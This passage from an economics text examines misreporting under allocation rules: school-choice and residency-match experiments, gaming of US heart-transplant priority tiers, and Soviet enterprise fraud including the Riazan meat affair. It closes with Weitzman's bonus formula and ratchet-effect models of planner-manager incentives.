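If everyone had been honest, the Boston mechanism would have done best in both settings. In the competitive setting, misreporting cost it $1.40 per person, and deferred acceptance did better. In the random setting, the two did about equally well.

The "as played" figures come from simulated groups that combine answers from different sessions. Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009), in *A Comment On*, repeated the calculation with many more combinations and found that deferred acceptance had no reliable lead over top trading cycles. They concluded that no rule was significantly more efficient than the others. Yet in the competitive setting, deferred acceptance still came out ahead of the Boston mechanism in almost all of their tests.

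Later experiments have consistently found less misreporting under deferred acceptance than under the Boston mechanism. The evidence is less settled on how deferred acceptance compares with top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof. In *School choice under complete information* (Chen, Liang and Sönmez, 2016), where participants were told everyone's preferences, top trading cycles had the highest rate of honest reporting and the most efficient outcomes. *School Choice and Information* (Pais and Pintér, 2006) found that people were much more likely to report honestly when they knew little about the other participants.

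### Who gains from a rule that people can manipulate

Under the Boston mechanism, a family that doesn't understand the rule can lose by being honest. If it lists an oversubscribed school first and its neighbourhood school second, it can lose both to families who understand the rule. Reformers argued that richer parents have more time and information to work out the best ranking, so a strategyproof rule would be fairer. Chen and Sönmez's experiment helped persuade Boston's school authorities to adopt such a rule, deferred acceptance.

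Manipulating well is hard. About 19% of Chen and Sönmez's participants followed the Minneapolis advice under the Boston mechanism. In the random setting, they earned $14.00 on average, against $12.50 for people who misreported in other ways. In the competitive setting, where good advice would have mattered more, they did no better than the others.

At Harvard, where everyone saw the results of the trial run, 82% of students submitted lists consistent with a best response to what the others were doing. Some of the rest relied too much on the May trial run and ranked a course lower because it had looked safe. Some of them lost the course when it filled up in July.

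Yet misreporting can also leave everyone better off, by showing how much people care. Suppose three children are applying to schools A, B and C, which have one place each, and a lottery breaks ties. The first two children value A at 8, B at 2 and C at 0. The third values them at 6, 4 and 0. Under deferred acceptance, all three honestly rank A first, B second and C third, so each child has an equal chance of each school, worth about 3.3 on average.

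Under the Boston mechanism, the third child can list B first and be certain to get it, which is worth 4 to her. The other two then have an even chance of A or C, which is also worth 4. Her false list shows that she minds losing A less than they do, which an honest ranking could not. But this works only if her family understands the rule.

According to *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, honesty can be an equilibrium under the Boston mechanism if families are in symmetric positions and do not know each other's preferences. The mechanism can then be more efficient than deferred acceptance. Laboratory experiments confirmed this. The case for a strategyproof rule is therefore stronger in a district where families compete for the same few schools than in one where tastes differ.

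### False reports that cannot help

Even when a strategyproof rule makes it safe to report honestly, people may still misreport if they don't believe that it does. In 2014, graduate programmes in psychology in Israel began assigning places using a version of deferred acceptance. Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious, had no conditions, and paid from about $2,000 a year to slightly more than the median salary. Programmes could not see applicants' lists, so applicants did not need to appear modest.

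In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in one of these programmes. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organizers had told applicants in every email and letter that false preferences could only hurt them. The website also showed an alert to anyone who listed only one version of a place.

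Hassidim and colleagues estimate that only between 3 and 10 of the 130 applicants who made this mistake in their main sample lost a scholarship as a result. Most would not have won one anyway, because weaker applicants were more likely to misreport. Applicants whom no programme found acceptable were about twice as likely to misreport as the rest. In a later survey, applicants most often said that they thought their chances were slim or that they were trying to improve their odds of admission.

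These applicants tried to be strategic under a rule that gave them no reason to be. Switching to a strategyproof rule therefore protects uninformed people who report honestly, but not those who wrongly believe that honesty is naive.

Some American medical graduates misreport their preferences when they apply for hospital training posts, which are also assigned through a form of deferred acceptance. Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 medical schools for *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, and 17% described their own preference lists as untruthful, while 5% gave strategic reasons. Strategic misreporting was more common among men, students with weaker grades and those entering competitive specialties.

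Such surveys probably miss many cases. In Israel, only 29 of the 53 respondents who had ranked a scholarship too low or left it out admitted it. *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) avoided this problem by giving 1,714 medical students a similar, incentivized matching task just after they had been through the real match. In that task, 23% misreported.

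Weaker applicants might misreport more because they understand the rule less well, or because they expect to be rejected. Hassidim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with data from an experiment by Shengwu Li. People in groups of four each ranked four cash prizes. A computer then went through the group in order of a random priority score between 1 and 10, highest first, and gave each person the prize they had ranked highest among those left. Everyone should have ranked the prizes from largest to smallest, but 29% of the lists were in some other order. People with a score of 1 were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than people with a score of 10. Ability cannot explain this difference because the scores were random, so poor prospects alone seem to lead people to misreport.

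Some of these reports may not be mistakes. *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, 2019) suggests that people may avoid ranking a long shot first because hoping for it would make the likely rejection more painful. Strategyproofness rests on the assumption that people care only about the outcome. If they also care about disappointment, ranking the scholarship last could be sensible, but the list would still mislead anyone who used it to learn how much applicants value scholarships.

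Misreporting can lower payoffs even under a strategyproof rule, where it cannot help the person who does it. In Chen and Sönmez's random setting, it lowered the average payoff under top trading cycles by $1.75, more than the $1.30 it cost under the Boston mechanism. Comparisons between manipulable and strategyproof rules should therefore account for how people actually behave under both. Budish and Cantillon's simulation of random serial dictatorship assumed that every student would report honestly, which the Israeli data make doubtful.

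### Moving up the waiting list for a heart

Organ waiting lists depend on reports of need, and doctors report need partly through the treatments they choose. According to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, the United States used to sort heart transplant candidates into three broad tiers, and most candidates were in the top tier. In October 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, introduced a finer ranking that depends heavily on the kind of device supporting the patient's heart.

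There are now six levels, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient with a balloon pump, a temporary device, goes into status 2 if they meet strict blood-flow criteria. A stable patient with a durable implanted pump, who would previously have been in the second-highest tier, normally goes into status 4.

Doctors' choices changed quickly. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that the use of balloon pumps for patients awaiting a transplant rose by more than 300%, while the use of durable pumps fell. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic* describes patients with less common heart conditions, who generally benefit little from the treatments that earn priority. Most joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 when they received a heart, apparently because their doctors had given them balloon pumps.

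A doctor who does this doesn't have to falsify anything, since the patient really has the pump. But if the patient would have received a different treatment under the old rule, the pump is weaker evidence of how urgently he needs a heart. The sudden rise suggests that this happened often.

There are also innocent explanations. A temporary pump is a more reasonable treatment when a heart is likely to arrive soon, and the new rule made a quick transplant more likely. Patients on the list may also have been sicker than before. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart* compares high-urgency patients before and after the change. After the change, fewer died or deteriorated while waiting, and three-year survival was similar. The study favors the explanation that the rule sent hearts to patients at greater risk, as its designers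 intended. Even if doctors were gaming the rule, it may have been better than the one it replaced.

Patients with durable pumps had reason to disagree, since they had lost their place in the queue. The network has since approved a further change, which moves stable patients up to status 3 after six years on a durable pump and to status 2 after eight (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026, *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy for Adult Heart Transplant*).

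Time on a pump is much harder to manipulate than the choice of device, because a doctor cannot speed it up. But according to *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*, many patients, advocacy groups and transplant programmes objected that waits of six and eight years were too long, because patients run a high risk of complications from the device in the meantime.

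## How Soviet enterprises misled their planners

The directors of Soviet enterprises reported to their planners every month from the end of the 1920s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, whereas students choosing courses and graduates applying for hospital posts deal with a central optimizer only occasionally. Planners got much of what they knew about a factory from its director, whose pay and career depended on how the factory's results compared with the plan.

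### From the first target to the final report

The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, set the main priorities. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned them into targets for ministries, which divided the targets among enterprises. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), the five-year plans mainly allocated investment between sectors and could group goods into a few hundred categories. The annual plan specified how much of each good every industrial enterprise had to produce and what supplies it would receive, so planners had to distinguish ploughs from milking machines.

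Planners needed figures from enterprises to fill in that much detail. Before the plan became final, enterprises told their ministries how much they could produce and what labour, materials and equipment they would need. A director gained by understating his capacity, because a lower target was easier to meet. He also gained by overstating his needs, because supplies often failed to arrive and the ministry might raise his target during the year. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, explains that directors had to keep their spare workers and materials secret. These reserves were illegal, and planners would have put them to use if they had known about them.

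Central plans did not specify exactly which supplier would deliver what to whom, so enterprises negotiated contracts with each other every year. Because most goods were scarce, suppliers had a strong bargaining position. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) describes defence suppliers who exaggerated their costs, refused to let anyone check them, and delayed signing until well into the contract period.

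Factories could also make a target easier to meet by exaggerating their costs, because most targets were in rubles. Planners valued output at fixed prices, but a new product had no past price, so they based its price on the costs the factory reported. Suppose a factory must produce machines worth 1,000,000 rubles, and its new model costs 1,000 rubles to make. If the director persuades planners that it costs 1,250, he can meet the target with 800 machines instead of 1,000. Factories therefore had a reason to keep redesigning their products, whether or not the changes helped buyers.

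Once the plan was final, directors wanted their output to look large instead of small. Kushnirsky describes an example in *Soviet Planning*, drawing on almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan. Before a reform in 1965, the main measure of output included unfinished goods, which managers understated in their figures for the plan and overstated when they reported results.

Suppose a factory expects to finish goods worth 900,000 rubles and to have another 100,000 rubles' worth in progress. Its director tells the planners that only 60,000 will be in progress, so they set a target of 960,000 instead of 1,000,000. The year goes badly, and the factory finishes goods worth 840,000, with 90,000 in progress. If the director reports 120,000 in progress, his reported output exactly meets the target. Half-built machines are hard to value, so an inspector would have trouble proving that he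 lied.

A Soviet factory director who missed his monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic monthly salary, and in some cases as much as 200%. Harrison cites these figures from Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés. A director at 99% of his target could secure the bonus by exaggerating his output by about 1%. Other managers shared in the bonuses, so they had a reason to keep quiet about the exaggeration.

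Berliner's interviewees said that managers rarely dared to invent figures outright, but often "borrowed" output by counting production from the first days of the next month towards the current one. The factory then started the next month behind, which gave its director a stronger reason to borrow again.

### Frauds in the archives

Russians called fictional output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Reporting it was a crime, because state plans had the force of law. Harrison studied the practice using court and party records that became available after the Soviet collapse.

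The court records come from a crackdown that the government secretly ordered in July 1946. The crackdown led to 160 trials by June 1947, and officials in the Soviet republics summarized 59 of them for Moscow. The party records come from the commission that investigated misconduct by Communist Party members, and most managers were members. Its files from 1943 to 1962 contain 101 investigations of false accounting, and it found the complaint justified in 88 of them.

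| | Summarized trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Average loss to the state, in rubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Average distance from Moscow | 1,675 km | 807 km |

The average public-sector wage in 1946 was about 570 rubles a month, so even the smaller of the two average losses equaled about 18 years' pay.

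These averages do not measure how much a typical director exaggerated. The shares of the plan come from only 10 and 29 cases, all of which somebody discovered and thought worth reporting to Moscow. The Russian republic summarized only about a quarter of its 121 trials and may have chosen the most serious. Nobody knows how many complaints of false accounting reached the party commission, or how it decided which to investigate.

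The party files are more useful for showing how the frauds worked. Harrison sorts the frauds into four types, although some cases involved more than one type. Another 31 had too little detail to classify.

**Self-insurance** (5 cases) meant using hidden reserves to meet the plan. A textile factory used machines that its plan did not include, and an Uzbek cotton farm grew cotton on undeclared land. The goods were real, but each appeared more productive than it was. Harrison suspects such cases are rare in the files because the method usually worked. All five were discovered after insiders complained about other abuses.

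**Co-insurance** (21 cases) meant reporting goods as finished and making them later, with the buyer's consent. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August target, which it did not reach until 15 September. At the end of September, it still had 44% of that month's target to produce. The provincial party secretary knew about this and told the director to catch up by 5 October. The factory reported success on 2 October, but did not reach the September target until 15 October. In the meantime, the ministry awarded it third prize in a national competition. Its workers knew it hadn't earned the prize, and their grumbling probably helped expose the fraud.

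**Simple fraud** (15 cases) involved no plan to make up the shortfall. In the last days of 1960, officials in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plastering, water and heating, and some had no roofs. The city had done much the same the year before, when its executive shared out a million-ruble bonus for meeting the building plan.

In **joint ventures** (23 cases), nearly always in farming, the buyer took part in the fraud. In 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine were short of potatoes for their delivery plan. The state purchasing office gave them receipts for 2,000 tons and paid them 680,000 rubles, and they agreed to deliver in the spring. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they "bought back" the 2,000 tons at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had met their plan, and the office had bought and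 sold 2,000 tons at the usual profit. The farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

Planners could have used buyers to check sellers, much as an auctioneer can use one bidder's report to check another's. The 1965 reform tried something similar by counting only goods that the buyer had accepted. But Kushnirsky writes that buyers agreed to whatever suited their suppliers, because they could not meet their own plans if an offended supplier stopped delivering. Local party officials were no better a check, because their own reputations depended on reports that enterprises in their area had met their plans.

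### The Riazan meat affair

The largest known fraud began in December 1958, when the farming region of Riazan, south-east of Moscow, promised to deliver 75,000 tons of meat to the state in the coming year, up from 48,400. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat production. A few days after the promise, one of his aides arrived and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000 tons. Aleksei Larionov, the region's party leader, agreed (Gorlizki 2013, *Scandal in Riazan*).

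Khrushchev expected Riazan to triple its meat production because official figures showed that the region had tripled its milk yields between 1953 and 1958. But local officials had falsified the milk figures too, which led him to set a target that the region could not meet.

In December 1959, newspapers celebrated the delivery of 150,000 tons. Investigators later found that Riazan had really produced about 60,000. They traced most of the rest to three practices:

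- The region's agents bought 39,500 tons of meat and cattle elsewhere, including in Moscow shops, and delivered it as Riazan's own.
- Officials counted 31,200 tons of cattle that farms had kept for further fattening. The rules allowed some of this, but officials counted some animals twice and invented others.
- Officials created at least 16,800 tons on paper. Cooperatives sold meat back to the farms, which delivered it again, and officials wrote receipts for meat that did not exist.

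With the 60,000 tons of real production, these add up to 147,500 tons.

Moscow received warnings. In April 1960, a local procurement official, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev that farms had fulfilled their plan by exchanging papers, and asked where the meat was. The district party secretary called a meeting at which 13 speakers attacked Evtiukhin, and collected more than 60 signatures denying his claims. Evtiukhin backed down. Averkii Aristov, a senior party official in Moscow, later defended dismissing a warning from another district after about 60 people there denied it. "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" he asked. Sixty independent reports are much better evidence than one, but these signatories had all been drawn into the same campaign.

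Sources differ on when Larionov killed himself. Harrison's brief account places the suicide after the scandal became public in January 1961. Gorlizki's detailed chronology dates it to 22 September 1960, on the eve of Larionov's dismissal, and places emergency party meetings in December. The scandal left Riazan's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt. The party expelled five leading local officials, but nobody in the region faced criminal charges. When other leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964, they cited Riazan against him.

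Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, another farming region whose party leader was just as determined to win the meat race. In 1959, Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons, of which fake receipts accounted for less than 1,000. Gorlizki thinks the difference was trust. Larionov had protected and promoted the same district officials for years, and they were willing to take risks for him. Kirov's leader bullied and sacked his subordinates, so few were willing to lie for one another. Two regions are too few to prove this, but the comparison suggests that pressure from above was not enough to produce fraud on Riazan's scale.

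Meeting more of the target honestly could also have done more harm than lying. Larionov's campaign had already led farms to slaughter hundreds of thousands of cattle. Harrison points out that if the region had tried to supply more real meat, it would have had to kill even more of its herds, leaving consumers with less meat in later years.

### How much did they exaggerate?

Before the archives opened, most evidence came from émigrés, who generally agreed that small frauds were common and large ones rare. One former ministry official told researchers that serious people did not falsify reports because "everyone is checking up all the time". A CIA article on the validity of Soviet economic statistics drew on accounts from hundreds of refugees and concluded that the errors were probably too small to make production figures useless. A director who borrowed output from the next period had to subtract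 it from that period's figures, and if he kept falling behind, someone would eventually denounce him.

This testimony was limited because the Soviet authorities allowed only low-level staff to emigrate, and many émigrés knew of frauds only at second hand. Harrison's cases show that large frauds occurred and could last for months, but not that they were common, because large frauds were more likely to reach Moscow's files.

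Harrison argues that small frauds must have been far more common than appears in the records. In studies of scientists, about 2% admit to fabricating data, while 34% admit to lesser misconduct. If Soviet managers were at all similar, minor frauds should greatly outnumber major ones. Yet in nine out of ten trials where the share is known, the fraud exceeded 1.7% of the plan. Harrison infers that the authorities overlooked nearly all the small frauds. This fits the émigrés' accounts, although the comparison with scientists is loose.

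Economists measuring Soviet growth hoped they could ignore false reports. In 1956, Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. He argued that managers had no reason to exaggerate more in one year than in another, so false reports would inflate the level of output but not its growth. A constant 5% overstatement leaves the growth rate correct, but if the overstatement rises from 5% to 10%, an economy that has not grown at all appears to have grown by nearly 5%.

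Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield doubted that managers cheated at a steady rate, because they would have more reason to lie when their targets were harder. Harrison's party cases support this view. The cases came in three waves, during the war, near the end of Stalin's rule and around 1960, and the average fraud was larger in years with more cases. If investigators had merely become stricter, they should have picked up more small cases, which would have lowered the average.

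Harrison thinks that false accounting probably did not distort long-run growth rates much, though the figures for individual years are less reliable. Borrowing output from the next period lowered that period's total, and officials were supposed to correct the figures when they discovered a fraud.

Inflated prices may have distorted long-run growth figures more than false output counts did. A factory could inflate prices while counting its goods correctly, and the effect could build up as it kept introducing new models. Harrison and Kim compare official growth rates for 1951 to 1987 with CIA estimates designed to remove hidden price rises. For machinery, where factories could easily claim that a new model was better, the official rate was 11.2% a year and the CIA's was 5.6%. Over 36 years, output would grow about 46-fold at the official rate and about sevenfold at the CIA's. For fuels, the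 two rates were almost the same, at 5.6% and 5.5%. The CIA's estimates have their own errors, but we would expect this pattern if producers inflated prices by changing their products.

### What planners did about it

Planners knew that enterprises understated their capacity, and one response was to demand more than a director said he could produce. This punished directors who reported honestly. Suppose every factory can make 100 tonnes and most directors report 90. If planners add a ninth to every figure, those directors get a target of 100. A director who reports 100 gets a target of 111, misses it and loses his bonus, which gives him a reason to report 90 the next year.

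The planners' correction is also wrong for any director who lies more than average. A director who can produce 100 but reports 80 gets a target of 89, which he can easily meet. But if he produces the full 100, planners will raise his next target (the ratchet effect), so he has reason to produce less. Even false claims seldom went much above the target. In the 16 party cases where Harrison could find the figure, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%.

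Planners also allowed for misreporting of costs and prices. Harrison and Kim found that Stalin's Politburo sometimes limited the investment budget because it expected builders to raise their costs if the budget were larger. Kushnirsky describes how later planners, hoping to hold prices down, deliberately assumed that prices would rise more slowly than was likely. Prices still rose faster than the planners assumed, which made it easier for enterprises to exceed targets set in money.

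Gosplan checked requests for supplies against norms. Its electricity department, for example, compared the power industries requested with the average amount they used per unit of output. A norm can expose an inflated request, but it can also make an honest factory with old machinery appear to exaggerate.

Higher targets also led to more false reporting. Harrison explains this with a simple model in which a manager can meet a target with real output, false output or a mixture. Each becomes harder or riskier as he does more of it. Extra production may require overtime or worn-out machines, while a bigger lie needs more accomplices and is easier to detect. When the target rises, his best response is to increase both.

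In the mid-1970s, planners reduced growth targets, partly because they believed that managers under less pressure would use resources more efficiently. But Harrison and Kim argue that easing the pressure also led managers to keep more of their illicit money for themselves, when under demanding plans they had often spent it on helping their enterprises meet their targets.

Punishment was severe during crackdowns but otherwise rare. The courts imposed four death sentences during the 1946–47 campaign. However, about four out of five party cases ended with a transfer or something milder, and Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud. Good managers were scarce, and their superiors were often involved in the fraud. Unrealistic targets also made it hard to tell a disloyal manager from one who lied because he could not meet his target. Correcting the target would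 have required someone higher up to admit a mistake.

### Factories and households

Soviet directors reported on capacities and results, whereas a welfare optimizer needs to know what people want. The Soviet evidence therefore applies most directly to organizations whose members are paid or promoted according to figures they supply. Market economies have such organizations too. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of more than 2,600 firms, in which accounting fraud had affected 6.6% of firms whose senior executives received no performance-related pay, but 15.5% of those where such pay made up more than half of executives' pay. The firms may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that performance-related pay caused the fraud.

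Whether firms overstated or understated their output also depended on the rewards. The Jamestown Foundation reported that after Russia's market reforms in the 1990s, the main incentive for firms was to understate their output and so avoid tax. Some still overstated it to obtain bank loans or subsidies.

A household has less reason to lie than a Soviet director did, because its answer is one among millions and rarely matters, and it won't be fired for giving the wrong number. But as with Carla and the thermostat, it would still have a stake in the outcome even if it were paid a flat wage.

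False reports about preferences are also harder to expose than false reports about output. Residents of Cheliabinsk could see that their buildings had no roofs, and investigators could compare Riazan's receipts with the meat farms had delivered. If someone says a park is worth $400 to her when it is worth $40, there is no physical evidence to check her claim against.

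## The Soviet bonus formula that rewarded honest targets

From 1971, Soviet planners tried to give enterprise directors a reason to reveal how much they could produce. Until then, planners had set the target, so a director gained by understating his capacity. The new rules let him choose his own target and paid him more for choosing a higher one.

Some Soviet economists had already argued that orders from above were not enough. In *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, Fedorenko (1967) wrote that a factory's real contribution mattered more than whether it beat its plan, and that planners could not draw up very demanding plans without the "initiative and economic interest" of enterprises.

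Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), reduced the new rules to a formula. The manager names a target T and later produces y. His bonus is

base + βT + α(y − T) if he produces at least T, or

base + βT − γ(T − y) if he falls short.

The manager earns β for each unit he promises and α for each unit beyond his promise, and he loses γ for each unit he promises but fails to deliver. The formula rewards honest targets only if α < β < γ. Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

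Suppose the base is 100, the three rates are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and the manager knows that he can produce exactly 100 units.

| Target he names | Base | For the target | For the difference | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | +48 | +6 | 154 |
| 100 | 100 | +60 | 0 | 160 |
| 120 | 100 | +72 | −24 | 148 |

If he names 80, he earns only 0.3 for each of the last 20 units, instead of the 0.6 he would have earned by promising them. If he names 120, he earns 0.6 for each of the 20 units he can't produce, then pays back 1.2 for each. He does best by naming 100, and the planner can get him to do so without knowing his capacity.

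Planners could also have removed the reason to lie by abolishing targets and paying a fixed amount per unit, but then they wouldn't have known in advance how much each factory would make. Weitzman thought this mattered most for goods that other factories use. If a tractor factory gets too few ball bearings, it may have to stop work, while an unexpected surplus of bearings is almost worthless.

### When the manager is unsure

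A manager seldom knows exactly how much he will produce. Suppose he is considering whether to raise his target by one unit. If he turns out to produce that unit, he earns 0.6 for it instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.3. If he doesn't, he earns 0.6 for the promise and pays 1.2 for breaking it, a loss of 0.6. He should keep raising the target until the possible loss, weighted by its probability, equals the possible gain. If p is the probability of falling short, this happens when

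p(γ − β) = (1 − p)(β − α), so p = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With these rates, p is 0.3/0.9, or one third. If he thinks output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 110, he names 90, although he expects to produce 95 on average.

The formula therefore leads the manager to report a quantile of the forecast, the level that output has a given probability of falling below. A planner who wants the median can lower γ to 0.9, which makes p one half and leads this manager to name 95.

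Weitzman recommended that β reflect the value of a unit that planners can count on, α the value of an unexpected unit, and γ the loss from being a unit short. That loss is probably large for raw materials, because a shortage can hold up a whole chain of factories. If γ were 3, the manager in the example would name a target of about 83, with only a one-in-nine chance of falling short. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

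A manager who dislikes risk will name a lower target than the formula predicts. A planner who doesn't know how cautious the manager is can infer only that the manager has at least a two-in-three chance of meeting the target.

The manager can name a higher target if he is able to put in extra effort. Suppose he can make up any shortfall with overtime, and he dislikes the overtime for each unit as much as losing 0.9 of bonus. This is less than the penalty of 1.2, so he prefers to work the overtime, and 0.9 replaces γ in his calculation. He names a target of 95 and always produces at least that much.

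### How later targets undo the reward

The formula rewards honesty within a single year, but what a manager reveals this year can affect his bonus in later years. Planners set the base indirectly, by proposing a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it, and the manager could then choose a higher or lower target. A tentative target of 90 with a bonus of 154 gives the base of 100 used in the table, because 154 − 0.6 × 90 = 100. If planners later raise the tentative target to 100 and still offer 154 for meeting it, the base falls to 94, and the manager receives 6 less for the same output.

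If there is a ratchet effect, so that each extra unit of output the manager reveals this year raises every later tentative target by one unit, revealing a unit adds 0.6 to his bonus once and takes 0.6 off it in every later year.

Suppose he can produce 100 units this year only because of unusually good raw materials, and will return to 90 next year. If he reveals the extra output, he earns 160 this year and 148 in each of the next four, for a total of 752. If he hides it and produces 90 every year, he earns 154 a year, for a total of 770. Hiding also pays if he could produce 100 every year, but only with overtime that he dislikes as much as losing 4 of bonus a year. Revealing the extra output is then worth 156 to him in the first year and 150 in each of the next four, for a total of 756.

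Weitzman acknowledged that the new formula did not eliminate this problem, but he thought it would be less severe because, under the rules, planners were supposed to set each year's figures at the start of a five-year plan and not change them afterward. A manager could then benefit from his honesty for several years before planners raised his targets to match, although he would still have a reason to hold back as the next plan approached.

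Weitzman returned to the problem in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), which models an enterprise whose targets respond to its past results. A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a bonus. Suppose a manager earns 0.6 for each unit above his target, and planners close a fraction λ of the gap between the target and his actual output every year. An extra unit this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If he discounts future bonuses at a rate r per year, the later losses add up to 0.6 × λ/(λ + r), which leaves him with

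0.6 × r/(λ + r).

If λ is one half and r is 10%, the extra unit is worth only 0.1 to him, a sixth of the official rate. He will produce it only if he minds the effort less than 0.1.

### A planner who cannot make promises

This calculation assumes that planners follow a fixed rule when they revise targets. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983; journal version 1985) argue that real planners seldom commit to such a rule. They study a planner who deals with a firm for two years and in the second year makes whatever offer is best for him at that point.

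Here is a numerical version of their example. A firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Producing y units costs an inefficient firm y²/2 and an efficient one y²/4. Each unit is worth 10 to the planner, after allowing for the cost of paying for it. In the first year, the planner offers 10 per unit, less a fixed charge of 50. An inefficient firm produces 10 units and breaks even. An efficient firm would do best in that year by producing 20.

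| What the efficient firm does | First-year output | First-year gain | Second-year gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals its efficiency | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Passes as inefficient | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

If the firm produces 20 units, the planner knows it is efficient and raises the charge to 100 in the second year, which takes the firm's entire gain. If it produces 10 and the planner believes it is inefficient, he repeats the first offer. The firm can then produce 20 units in the second year and keep 50, because there is no third year in which the planner could raise the charge.

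A planner who understands this will not take an output of 10 as proof that a firm is inefficient. Freixas and colleagues show that, depending on how much hiding costs, efficient firms may all reveal themselves, choose at random between revealing and hiding, or all hide, in which case the planner learns nothing.

The planner can discourage hiding by paying more per unit in the first year. In this example, he would have to pay about 14.1 for each unit, which is worth 10 to him, to be sure that an efficient firm reveals itself. Sometimes he does better to set terms so harsh that an inefficient firm refuses them. He then learns which kind of firm he has, but if it is inefficient, he loses its output for the year.

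The planner could solve the firm's problem by committing to the same offer in both years. An efficient firm would then gain 50 a year by producing 20 units and only 25 by producing 10. Being able to commit never hurts the planner, because he could always commit to what he would have done anyway. He could even commit to revising targets by a fixed rule. Freixas and colleagues cite a 1979 paper in which Bengt Holmström showed that such a rule is generally better than never revising targets, despite the ratchet effect.

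They suggest several reasons why planners don't commit. A planner can change the rules at will, and his successor may not feel bound by them. Writing plans that cover many years and thousands of enterprises takes a lot of work. Planners also learn things over time that have nothing to do with a firm's output, and to commit fully they would have to specify in advance how they would respond to each.

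Later results are at least as discouraging. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found that no first-period scheme could lead every type of firm to reveal itself. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study an employer who doesn't know a worker's productivity and can commit only to short contracts. If both are very patient, either the worker never reveals anything or the employer dismisses an unproductive worker at the start, depending on how likely the employer initially thought the worker was to be productive.

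### Do managers really hold back?

Not everyone accepts that the ratchet leads managers to understate their capacity. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in Soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) studied a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching his target and more for exceeding it, and found that he holds back output only under certain conditions. It also showed that planners can use the ratchet to make managers reveal how fast average capacity is growing.

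Suppose the manager in the earlier example can produce the extra 10 units every year without overtime. If he reveals them, he earns 160 in the first year and 154 in each of the next four, or 776 in total, compared with 770 if he hides them throughout. After the first year, the higher target takes away the reward for his extra output, but he is no worse off than if he had hidden it. He has a reason to hide output only if he might not be able to repeat it or if repeating it takes effort.

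Roland (1990) criticized the ratchet models for assuming that planners form expectations crudely, by extrapolating from past results. If planners instead anticipate how managers will behave, a manager who holds back may not get the lower target he hopes for.

Evidence from modern companies also shows that rising targets need not discourage people. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) uses annual surveys of high-level managers and executives from 2011 to 2019. Their targets rose after a good year, but they tended to find the new targets easier to meet, which suggests that their employers let them keep part of the benefit of doing well. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the view that rising targets do damage because planners cannot keep their promises.

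Factory workers may have had less reason to trust their employers. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies from 1931, 1952 and 1979 that documented workers deliberately restricting their output.

### The formula in Soviet factories

Accounts of how the formula worked in the Soviet Union are mostly unfavourable, but they do not measure whether managers' targets became more honest. Weitzman noted early reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding it and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when circumstances changed. The authorities had previously adjusted bonus schemes to reduce differences between enterprises. If they did this systematically, an enterprise that earned a large bonus could expect to lose part of it.

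The real rules were also more complicated than Weitzman's version. According to Kushnirsky, from 1973 an enterprise's bonus fund depended on how its annual targets compared with those in the five-year plan. These targets covered output growth, profitability, productivity and the share of high-quality products. Planners later added a penalty for late or missing deliveries. A manager could offset failure on one measure with success on another. The bonus rates for meeting the same target also varied substantially over time, so he could not be sure what setting an ambitious target would earn him.

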